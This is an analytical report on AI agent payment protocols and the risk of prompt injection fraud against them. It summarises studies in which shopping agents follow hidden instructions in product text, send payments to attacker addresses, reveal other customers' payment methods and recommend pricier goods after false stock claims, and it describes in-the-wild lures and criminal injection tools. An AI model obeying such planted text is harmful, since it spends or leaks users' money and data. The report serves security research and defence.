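Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token instead of the user's card number. Mastercard wants these tokens to keep the controls on the user's chosen card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google and gave it to the FIDO Alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, says AP2 defines how a user's consent is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent provides proof of it. The proof links the user's identity to the conditions she set, and each company sees only the parts it needs.

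Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has a narrower purpose, which is to help shops tell legitimate shopping agents from other bots. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature. *Protocol Deep Dive* contrasts this with AP2, which also records what the user authorized. An agent that has followed an injected instruction still has a valid signature, so the protocol alone offers little protection against prompt injection. A separate product, Visa Intelligent Commerce, provides the payment tokens and spending limits.

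OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It connects a chatbot to a shop's checkout so a user can buy something without leaving the conversation. In the version they launched, the user reviews the order and presses a button to pay. Stripe then gives the shop a token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

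Coinbase's x402 is the protocol least like a card payment. It uses stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, and is mainly for software that buys data or computing from other software. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment of that amount to that address, and the server delivers once it has checked the payment. Each signature authorizes one amount to one payee, but the seller chooses both. Unless the wallet's software limits spending, the agent can spend everything in the wallet.

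| System | Who holds the card details or money | Limits on the token or payment | Does a person confirm? | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Credential provider | One order, within the user's conditions | Either the order or the conditions | Depends on the payment method |
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Bank and Mastercard | One agent, within the user's conditions | Either the order or the conditions | Yes, through a card dispute |
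| Visa Intelligent Commerce with the Trusted Agent Protocol | Bank and Visa | Limits the user has set with Visa | Either the order or the limits | Yes, through a card dispute |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Stripe or another payment provider | One merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time | The order, as launched | Yes, through a card dispute |
| x402 | The agent's own wallet | One payee and amount per payment, with no overall limit | Usually not | No, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

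These systems can overlap. AP2's developers have published sample code for paying with either cards or x402, so a user who signs a mandate may be authorizing a card payment, which she could later dispute, or an x402 payment, which nobody can reverse. Mastercard has also worked with Alchemy, a blockchain company, on a payment option for agents that was due to roll out in September, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026).

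### What a thief could keep

A thief could steal through card payments by setting up a fraudulent shop and getting agents to buy from it. The shop would need an account with a payment processor, which normally checks the applicant's identity and may hold back some of the shop's takings. Cardholders generally have months to dispute a charge. If a dispute succeeds, the processor takes the money back from the shop, and it is likely to close an account that attracts many disputes. Thieves would then run short of merchant accounts, as the gangs that used Zeus ran short of money mules.

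The thief could instead have an honest shop send goods to an address the thief controls. A card dispute would return the victim's money at the shop's expense, but the thief would keep the goods. The thief would need somewhere to receive them and would probably have to resell them at a discount, unless the agent could buy something like a gift card, which needs no delivery.

A stablecoin payment reaches the thief's wallet within seconds, and no bank can take it back. The company that issues the stablecoin can sometimes freeze it, but only if someone reports the theft before the thief exchanges it for something else. Suppose a hijacked agent sends a thief $100. If the money goes by card to a fraudulent shop and 90% of victims get refunds, the thief keeps $10 on average. If it goes by stablecoin and the thief loses 10% converting it to cash, the thief keeps $90. Attacks on stablecoin wallets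 could then succeed one ninth as often and be just as profitable.

It is less clear who bears the loss. In an article on research it commissioned with the data company Artemis, Visa points out that if a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending, the responsible party could be the user, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer or the merchant. Dispute rules are also designed for cases with one clear order to examine, but agents may make thousands of payments an hour, some to other agents.

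AP2's signed mandates and receipts provide evidence for disputes, but the protocol leaves it to others to set the rules for resolving them. The evidence might not support the user's claim. If she had authorized the purchase of any sneakers under $200 and a hijacked agent bought a worthless pair for $199, the records would show that the purchase met her conditions.

American law is unclear on this too. Regulation E's limit on losses generally doesn't apply to transfers by someone the consumer has given access to the account. The rule was written with people in mind, and it is not obvious how it applies to an AI agent that a stranger has hijacked. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) links to a TechCrunch report from November 2026 that more banks were telling customers who use AI agents that the bank won't help them, even if they get hacked.

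Who bears the loss from a theft affects how much thieves can earn, because it affects how hard banks try to stop them. Florêncio and Herley argued that banks that promise refunds must be able to reverse payments. A bank that leaves the loss with the customer has less reason to reverse the payment or look for the accounts that receive stolen money. But customers who know they would bear the loss may be less willing to let an agent pay, which would leave thieves with fewer targets.

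### How much agents buy

Many more people ask AI for shopping advice than let it buy things. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. One in five shoppers started with AI during Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to American retail sites. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then pays on the shop's website has not given an agent authority to pay. An attacker might still be able to influence the advice, but would have to get the person to complete the purchase.

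The best figure for completed purchases comes from Stripe, whose Link wallet connects AI assistants to users' payment accounts. Landymore, citing the New York Times, reports that AI agents placed $20 million in orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe processed a total of $40 billion over the same period in 2025. If the total did not fall in 2026, agents accounted for at most about one dollar in 2,000. Stripe's head of economic research called it "a three-month-old technology" and said the company was happy with its growth.

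If a criminal had diverted 1% of those agents' spending, they would have taken $200,000 before any refunds. That would be a lot for a small gang to make in a weekend, but it would be hard to divert 1% of all the agent orders at a major processor without anyone noticing.

In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents are involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2% by value (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). The share by value is about four times Stripe's, possibly because the estimate counts purchases in which an agent only helped. If both percentages are right, the average purchase involving an agent is worth half as much as the average online purchase.

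Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). The number of partners is a poor measure of use, and Visa did not disclose how many of the 281 billion transactions it processed in its financial year came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that agentic commerce would remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business over the next four quarters. Visa expects automatic payment of business invoices to be among the first uses to catch on. Those payments would interest criminals more than consumer purchases such as sneakers, because they tend to be larger and supplier fraud is already profitable.

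Meta's Muse placed 53% of AI agent orders in data from Forter, a fraud-prevention company, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). An attack that worked on Muse could reach about half of this small market, but Meta could protect those users with a single fix. Muse is free, and Meta hopes to pay for it with fees on the purchases it completes. This gives Meta a reason to make buying as easy as possible, perhaps by asking users to confirm purchases less often.

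None of these figures separate purchases a user confirmed from those an agent made alone. Agents probably make few purchases alone. In September, PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported McInerney's view that consumers were using AI to shop but not yet letting autonomous agents control payments.

### Many tiny payments on x402

x402 probably handles most payments that no person confirms. Estimates of its use vary widely because many recorded transactions are tests or wash trades, in which someone pays themselves to make a service look busy.

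| Source | Period | Transactions | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Total as of February 2026, unadjusted | 161.3 million | $43.6 million | 27 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 21, 2026, without identified tests and wash trades | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Cryptopolitan | August 17, 2026, on four blockchains | | about $368,000 | just under 4 cents |

The averages in the KPMG and Visa rows are the total value divided by the number of transactions. Visa's article describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", which doesn't match its totals. The typical payment could still be that small if a few large ones raise the average. Visa's total value is about a third of KPMG's, though it covers a later date. *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* (Vaughn, 2026) describes 95% of the headline transaction volume as signaling, not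 commerce.

A thief cares much less about the number of payments than about how much money each wallet holds. KPMG counted about 417,000 buyers, so even the unadjusted total is only $104 per buyer. Payments of more than $1 made up roughly 95% of the value by early 2026, according to figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, reported by crypto.news. Getting a random agent to pay for one extra request would earn a thief a few cents. To earn more, the thief would have to empty the wallet or find the few agents that make large payments.

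Transaction counts have also been a misleading measure of adoption. Chainalysis attributed one sharp rise to the launch of a cryptocurrency token called PING, and activity fell when interest in the token faded. Visa's figures for the newer Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, are smaller still, at about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

### Could limited tokens make agents poorer targets?

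The protocols' designers have a good argument that agents could be less attractive to thieves than stored card numbers. A thief can try a stolen card number at almost any online shop until the bank cancels the card, but hijacking the agent in the sneaker example would let them spend at most $200 on one product at one shop within an hour. Stealing the payment token would not help much either, because it works only for that order. Kaushik expects standard protocols to raise the minimum level of security by replacing weaker credentials with limits that software can enforce.

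Short-lived mandates would also reduce the target density. Suppose a user has her agent make two purchases a month while she is away, and each mandate lasts an hour. The agent can then pay during only two of the roughly 730 hours in a month. If it read a malicious email at a random moment, the chance that it held a valid mandate would be about 1 in 365. An agent with a saved card can pay at any time.

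An attacker could avoid most of this difficulty by planting instructions where agents shop, such as on a product page, because an agent reading that page is much more likely to have a valid mandate. The conditions in the mandate would then matter more than its expiry time. A price limit alone would not prevent a profitable campaign, since a fraudulent shop that took $200 from each of 1,000 agents would collect $200,000 before disputes. A short list of approved shops would block the fraudulent shop, but the attacker could still collect money if the list included a marketplace where they could sell. Specifying the product in the mandate would make those marketplace sales difficult too.

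Narrow mandates are inconvenient. A user who wants an agent to do the weekly shopping won't want to approve a list of product numbers every time, and may prefer to sign one mandate with a monthly budget and a long list of shops. AP2 allows this, and its documentation gives a $1,000 budget as an example. Makers of coding agents have already responded to a similar inconvenience by having their agents ask for approval less often.

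The comparison with stored card numbers is also becoming less relevant. Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) put the share of its online transactions that use tokens at nearly 60%, and most of those don't involve agents. A thief who breaks into a shop that stores only tokens can't use them elsewhere. A fair test would compare fraud rates for purchases by agents and ordinary purchases with tokens, but there seem to be no public figures for this.

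The protocols also protect only the purchases made through them. A browser agent can still fill in an ordinary checkout page with a saved card, and the shop may not know that an agent is buying. As long as users can choose agents that use their existing accounts over agents that ask them to sign mandates, attackers can concentrate on the agents that use existing accounts.

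## Prompt injection tests against agent payments

When a shopper signs a mandate under AP2, Google's payment protocol, her signature proves what she agreed to buy, but not that her agent recommended it based on what she wanted. Suppose she asks for running shoes, and a shop's listing falsely says that a $140 pair has replaced a discontinued $90 pair. The agent recommends the $140 pair and she approves the order. Every signature is valid, because she did agree to buy those shoes at that price.

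AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol relies on the conditions in a user's mandates to limit the damage. Four studies in 2026 tested what an attacker could still do. The researchers worked almost entirely on their own copies of the software, and none of the attacks moved real money.

### Ten searches for basketball shoes

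In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system modelled on AP2's first version. It had separate agents for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the company holding the card details, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every request was for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes.

The researchers hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first. The agent did so in all 10 trials, but never put an irrelevant product first in 10 trials without the instruction. In six of the attacks, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, such as for a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the instruction may have mattered less. With only 10 trials of a single request, the true success rate could be as low as 72%. The study measured rankings, not sales, and the user still had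 to approve the order and might have noticed the wrong brand.

In another test, the attacker was a customer who tried to talk the system into revealing other customers' data. The system complied in 2 of 10 trials and partly complied in 3 more. This is a serious but ordinary flaw. The database should check who is logged in before it releases anything, whatever the agent requests.

### Flaws that work on any model

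The July study *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) describes 33 weaknesses in the software around the agent, most of which a better model would not fix. Eleven are in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and pays for their work in cryptocurrency. One of those eleven combines three others. Another eight are in uAgents, Fetch.ai's framework for building agents, and 14 are in the sample code for AP2 version 0.2.

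The flaw most useful to a thief is in how CoralOS servers set up payments, and it doesn't involve a language model. When a CoralOS server hires an agent from another server, it requests a wallet address from that server and makes the address the recipient of the payment, without checking who owns it. Louck ran the real CoralOS code against a malicious server, and it accepted the attacker's address. The test did not include a payment because the service that gives out test currency limits how much anyone can get. A list of approved addresses would probably have blocked the attack, but none of the three platforms has one by default.

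The evidence on AP2 is thinner. Louck tested only one of the 14 attacks on the running sample software and established the rest mainly by analysing the code. Three of the flaws exist only in the Python samples, and the other 11 are in both the Python and Go samples or in the specification itself. The samples are not a payment service, although developers in a hurry do copy sample code. Google's reward program for open-source flaws declined the reports.

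Louck also built a filter that sits between agents and commerce platforms. It blocked most of the attacks that reached it, but 14 of the 33 weaknesses are in places it cannot monitor.

In the study's one prompt injection test, a marketplace's description of a payment service contained an instruction for agents to send payments to the attacker's address, supposedly for compliance reasons. Louck tried three versions of the text on eight models, with 180 trials for each model.

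| Model | Trials in which the agent chose the attacker's address |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The models that did worst date from 2024 and 2025. But age and size don't fully explain the results, since Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, never chose the attacker's address. Louck attributes the difference to training. All 1,440 trials cost 72 cents, so a criminal could afford to test an injection on every popular model before using it.

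Planting the text would be much harder than writing a product description. In Louck's test, the attacker ran a fake copy of the marketplace server, which in real life would mean breaking into the server or hijacking its web address.

### What version 0.2 fixed and what it left

In AP2's first version, an attacker could reuse a signed mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 makes this much harder by tying each mandate to a particular order or to the agent's key.

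The new version still has some gaps of this kind. AP2 forbids an agent from signing a new order that overlaps with an earlier one until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed, but payment companies can choose whether to refuse the extra order. Louck also found that the specification doesn't enforce limits on who receives the money.

Those limits matter because AP2 relies on them to contain prompt injection. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, point out that version 0.2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one that buys while the user is away sets a maximum price and a list of approved payees. The one that asks the user to confirm purchases sets no conditions, so protection depends entirely on her noticing that something is wrong. The agent also looks up her payment methods before any mandate exists, so no condition can apply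 to the lookup.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed version 0.2 in August and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated as high. Eight outside experts applied the same scoring rules to 25 of the threats and reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that the scoring is consistent, but not how likely the attacks are.

The researchers found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built one and demonstrated five attacks that covered all eight high-rated threats. They report no success rates. Each attack depends on particular mistakes by whoever set up the system.

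In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and it omits the payee from its quote. The shopping agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no named payee. A second agent is meant to catch such differences, but it lets them through because a software update has loosened its instructions. The user sees the $80 described as headroom and signs. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

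The merchant makes that extra $30 only if a lot goes wrong, including the user approving a figure she never asked for. Aviv and colleagues propose fixing this by having ordinary software compare the limit with the user's own number before she signs.

Another attack by Aviv and colleagues needs no prompt injection. A fraudster with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent and fills in the payment's risk field with a low risk score and a false statement that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. Nothing in AP2's sample code verifies this field. The researchers did not test how card networks and banks, which have their own fraud checks, would respond.

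### A false claim about stock

Louck and colleagues published the largest of the four injection tests in September. They used AP2's unmodified sample code, with the shopping agent that sets no conditions, and let the attacker control a merchant's product text. They ran the test on cheap models from Google's Flash-Lite series, which the sample uses by default.

| What the merchant's text did | Model | Trials | Success rate |
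|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Told the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Falsely claimed that the cheaper product was unavailable or had a successor | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The rates for the two instruction attacks come from the third round of wording. In the first round they were only 32% and 14%, and the researchers changed only the wording between rounds. A criminal using an untested injection should expect rates closer to those of the first round, but little stops criminals from practising too, with a public sample and a cheap model.

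The false claim about stock contains no instruction, so learning to ignore instructions in product text does not protect a model against it. The claim worked on all 17 Google models that the researchers tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the expensive models were no safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro never sent a payment to the attacker's address in Louck's July test, but in this test it accepted the false claim 61.9% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted it 41.1% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted it in only 1.2% of trials, because it usually checked with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn to verify such claims.

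The researchers also tried the claim on Google's consumer assistant, the only finished product tested in the four studies. They put two products on a web page and asked the assistant for a recommendation. When the page contained no false claim, the assistant never chose the more expensive product in 12 trials. When the page contained one, the assistant chose that product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. The assistant rejected the strongest claim all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat, so Google's protection seems to have covered text typed by users but not the web pages the assistant reads.

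The assistant only made a recommendation and did not buy anything. It also had information from only one page, whereas a real shopper's assistant might compare several shops and find the cheaper product in stock at one of them.

Conditions would have stopped many of the attacks on the payment itself. Louck and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against 27 models by using false statements to change the order or the choice of product. They checked the results against the conditions that AP2's other sample agent sets. The list of approved payees blocked all 634 redirected payments. A maximum price equal to the price the user had asked for blocked all 534 inflated charges and all 567 switches to a more expensive product. It missed all 597 unrequested extras because they did not change the total. Developers could therefore prevent the most direct forms of theft by filling in fields that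 version 0.2 already provides.

### A defence that checks the order

Louck and colleagues' own defence, A-VIP, mostly ignores the merchant's text and checks whether the order matches what the user saw and asked for. It works in four steps:

1. When a shop displays its products, the software around the agent records each product, its price and the currency.
2. When the shop signs a cart, the software compares it with that record. Every item must appear there at the same price, the quantity can't exceed the request, and the total must add up. The payee must be the merchant that displayed the product. The software also rejects reused mandates and extra carts under one approval.
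3. If the user has set no budget and the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets her request, the software asks her to confirm.
4. To pay, the agent requests a token using only the number of the current session. The company that holds her card details works out who is logged in, so the agent can't name another customer. The token works once, for that cart and that merchant, and soon expires.

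A text scanner also looks for injected instructions, but only as a backup. When attackers could see its verdicts and keep rewriting their text, they got 79% of the cart attacks past it. The scanner also blocked 6 of 50 harmless but unusual texts.

The comparison in step 2 rejected all seven types of altered cart. The researchers tested the token design with a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system. The program found no way to reach another customer's payment methods.

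Steering, in which a false claim changes the agent's choice of product, is harder to stop. The cart comparison accepted all 68 steered carts because each contained a real product at its listed price. The confirmation rule flagged all 68, but this was almost inevitable because the promoted product always cost more. Nobody tested how many shoppers would then say no, and the false claim that persuaded the agent might well persuade them too.

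The rule also interrupts honest purchases. In 24 harmless requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it triggered a confirmation request in all 16 that had no budget and in none of the eight that did. Setting a budget removes the interruption, but it also lets a dishonest shop steer the agent to a more expensive product within that budget. With a $150 limit, the $140 shoes would go through without confirmation.

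A-VIP needs about 20 milliseconds of computing per purchase and no extra calls to a language model, each of which can take seconds. Adoption would be harder, because card-holding companies and merchants' payment processors would both have to change their systems. The token would not protect purchases made at merchants that had not yet switched. In a real shop, software would also have to decide which products meet the shopper's request, probably from descriptions the merchant wrote.

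### Which attacks would earn a criminal money

The attack that succeeded most often on AP2's default model, looking up another customer's payment methods, is probably the least useful to attackers. It revealed only a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which can't be used to charge the card but might make a phishing message more convincing. Google accepted the flaw as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix when the study came out.

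Steering a sale is closer to false advertising than to theft. If a shop makes a 20% profit on the $140 shoes, each steered sale earns it $28, so it would need about 357 sales to make $10,000. At a success rate of 73.3%, about 490 agents would have to read the listing, assuming every shopper approved the order. The shop has little trouble keeping the money, because customers get real shoes and many will never complain. A thief could take the whole $140 by never sending the shoes, but only until the card disputes began. Steering is therefore more attractive to an unscrupulous seller than to a thief. The publisher of money-radar, the OpenClaw skill that pushed financial products for commission, was already doing something similar.

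A thief who redirects payments would profit most from stablecoins, because those payments are usually final. But the thief has to change the address before the agent's wallet signs. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,653 stablecoin payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402. In 98.7% of them, anyone who got hold of the signature could have submitted it. But the usual x402 signature fixes the payee and the amount, so the money would still have gone to the intended payee. The study does not cover manipulation before signing, which it treats as a separate problem.

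An attacker who did get a false address into the agent's input would earn little from typical x402 payments. The average payment in Visa's figures is 14 cents, so the attacker would have to redirect 200 payments to match the $28 from one steered sale of shoes. CoralOS payments for hired agents may be larger, but Louck gives no figures for them.

The camera merchant's extra $30 is comparable to the profit on the shoes, and the merchant could answer a complaint with a mandate for up to $80, signed by the user. The false risk score could be worth more, but only to someone who already has stolen cards. It would be worth more as more shops accept AP2, whether or not shoppers' agents are vulnerable to injection.

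The success rates are hard to apply to today's shopping agents. Several of the tested models already have successors, and no study measured how often real shoppers approved manipulated orders. None reports results for Meta's Muse, which placed about half of the agent orders in data from Forter, a fraud-prevention company. If Muse checks claims about stock as carefully as Claude Opus 5 did, a dishonest shop would lose most of the sales it gains by steering agents in half the market. If Muse behaves like the Gemini models, the same claim in a product listing could work on a large share of all shopping agents.

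## Web pages and criminal tools aimed at agents

Researchers planted the text themselves in all of those payment tests. Others have looked for text that other people planted, by scanning the public web, following criminal forums and monitoring the prompts that their customers' AI systems receive. Their findings are the best available evidence of attackers' interest in agents, but finding planted text does not show that any agent obeyed it. Most of these organisations also sell defences, so they have a reason to make the threat sound large.

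### Planted text on the public web

For its April 2026 search, Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages of the English-language web each month. Software first picked out pages with phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the text by whether it fit the page's subject, and people checked the results. Searching for the phrases alone would have been misleading, because most pages that contain them are articles about prompt injection.

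Most of the real injections were pranks, advice on how to summarize the page, attempts to get an AI to recommend a business, or attempts to keep AI away. One site owner tried to lure AI systems to a second page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google thought these were crude and unlikely to work.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would roughly triple in a year, but one three-month change is weak evidence of a trend. Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it contains no email, which is how an attacker would reach an office assistant or a support agent.

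*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

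| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI malfunction or produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the AI's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

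Some injections had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Thirteen injections, fewer than one in 1,000, were attempts to steal information. Nine of these targeted the AI's own instructions and four targeted other secrets. None of the categories covers payments. Many of the other injections came from website owners who didn't want AI companies collecting their text. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about 80% of the injections themselves, and under 2% came from comments and other user contributions.

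The injections were repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 sites. Reusable text is one feature of an industrialized campaign, but getting an AI to return random numbers makes no one any money. Some templates also have high counts because of a single operator. One that asks for a story appeared 1,463 times on two sites.

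About two thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy.

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they probably missed the most capable attackers. Such a search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. A criminal can also show the planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. The counts are therefore minimums and overrepresent people who made no effort to avoid detection.

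Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by giving 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asking for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial ones such as GPT. The rate was highest when software had reduced the page to plain text, probably because this removed the signs that the instruction had been hidden from human readers. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have sent a file or made a payment.

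### A $3 license key and a $5,000 transfer

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a fraud aimed at coding agents. Someone had set up a website that looked like the documentation for requests-secure-v2, a fake Python library. The operator filled the page with keywords so it would come up in searches about installing the library or fixing errors.

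An agent that opened the page would read text, hidden from human visitors, claiming that the agent's program was failing because it lacked a license and that a $3 developer key would fix this. The operator repeated the claim in the page's structured data, a block of labelled facts meant for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to the operator's wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, code on the page displayed a made-up key, so the purchase would seem to have worked.

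Nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were instructions for the AI to abandon its task. The $3 page instead presented the payment as part of the task. The false claim about stock that misled shopping agents in the tests of Google's payment protocol worked in a similar way.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and make payments, in a sealed environment with no real money. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models, but the share of attacks that would succeed could be different, because Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model and some models have far more users than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted every attempt in Louck's payment test, so a model that resists one injection may still follow another.

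Zscaler set no spending limit, to measure the worst case, but most limits would allow a $3 payment anyway. A list of approved payees would have blocked the payment, as would requiring the user to confirm each purchase, if the user noticed that this one made no sense.

The operator put more work into this than a prankster would. Zscaler found a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. Their names refer to sneaker releases, restaurant bookings and visa applications, among other things, so the operator seems to have been trying out different kinds of agent. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* had described one of the ten sites in March, when the site carried hidden text telling agents to buy a $45 pair of running shoes. The operator had therefore been active for at least four months and was reusing the same method.

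The evidence that agents ever paid is much weaker. The page showed human visitors the same payment options, so any money it brought in could have come from developers who fell for it. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts listed on the page, and Zscaler suggests that the operator may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. Outsiders can look up payments to an Ethereum wallet but not card payments through Stripe, so some agents may have paid by card without anyone else knowing. The project may also have begun as an experiment. The hidden text on the running-shoe page described the purchase as a test that the agent would fail if it did not act immediately, though a thief might use the same wording to hurry an agent.

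The best-known demand for money is far less convincing as a fraud. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes a page with a hidden comment that told AI agents to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. Sewani thinks the exact amount and step-by-step instructions show that the comment was meant for immediate use. But few agents can send $5,000 without anyone's approval. An owner would also soon notice the loss and could dispute the payment, whereas a missing $3 might go unnoticed. The PayPal account has the same name as one of the two websites that carried the text. That seems careless for a thief, so the text may be a site owner's joke.

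Unit 42 had described the same page in March, so the two reports are evidence of only one case. Neither reports that anyone paid.

Several of Sewani's other examples also look more like jokes or puzzles than crimes. One site's author wanted AI summaries to credit him by name and to keep mentioning cows. Hidden text on another page includes a request for a secret API key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Sewani thinks the repeated wording on different sites suggests organised tools, but people copying a well-known phrase from each other would produce the same pattern.

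### Using an AI's judgment to defraud people

Some of the more plausible criminal uses don't require an agent that can pay. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The seller had planted 24 injections in the page, hidden and encoded in different ways, to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve this one. The AI only needed the power to approve advertisements, because the money would come from the people who saw them.

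This also avoids most of the difficulty of cashing out, because a fraudulent seller can already take payments. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past an ad checker in practice. Still, the seller planted 24 variations, which suggests they expected an AI to read the page and thought approval was worth some effort.

In Zscaler's second, similar case, somebody had copied the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the copy as the official site and to rank it first when people asked how to log in. In Zscaler's test, no model accepted the copy when it was also given the real site. Without the real site, two of the 26 models accepted it. GPT-5.4 did so only when it was given the copy alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only when it was given the copy alone.

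A criminal who already runs fake login pages can add a paragraph of hidden text to each with very little effort. The text could be worth adding even if it worked on few models, since the page would still catch people who found it through an ordinary search. Barracuda found a phishing email that similarly targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. An increase in planted text would therefore not necessarily mean that criminals had stopped targeting people.

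### Injection tools for sale

Proofpoint's July 2026 report describes tools that criminals were advertising to each other, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. There were four kinds:

- An email generator adds white text on a white background. In Proofpoint's example, an ordinary-looking request for financial data contains a hidden instruction to upload sensitive files.
- A PDF generator hides a command inside a document such as a confidentiality agreement. Antivirus products find nothing wrong with the file because it contains no malicious code.
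- A calendar generator puts the instruction in a meeting's agenda. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant may then read it while summarizing the day.
- A web page generator places instructions in advertisements, for example in the written description of an image. An advertisement can load on many sites, so the attacker would not have to attract agents to a page of their own.

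These tools target agents that can access mail and files, which Google's search of the web could not cover. But Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and had not seen anyone use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. It also doubts that some of the tools' output would work. In the PDF example, the command sits in a part of the file that an agent may never read.

The tools also seem to solve only the easy part of the problem, which is hiding text on a page, something anyone can do by making it white. A thief also needs wording that current models will follow and an agent that can send the data out, and Proofpoint reports no tests of either. The tools cost much less than the $500 to $1,000 a month that criminals pay to rent the Mac malware Atomic Stealer. That could mean that sellers don't expect buyers to earn much, or only that the tools are cheap to make.

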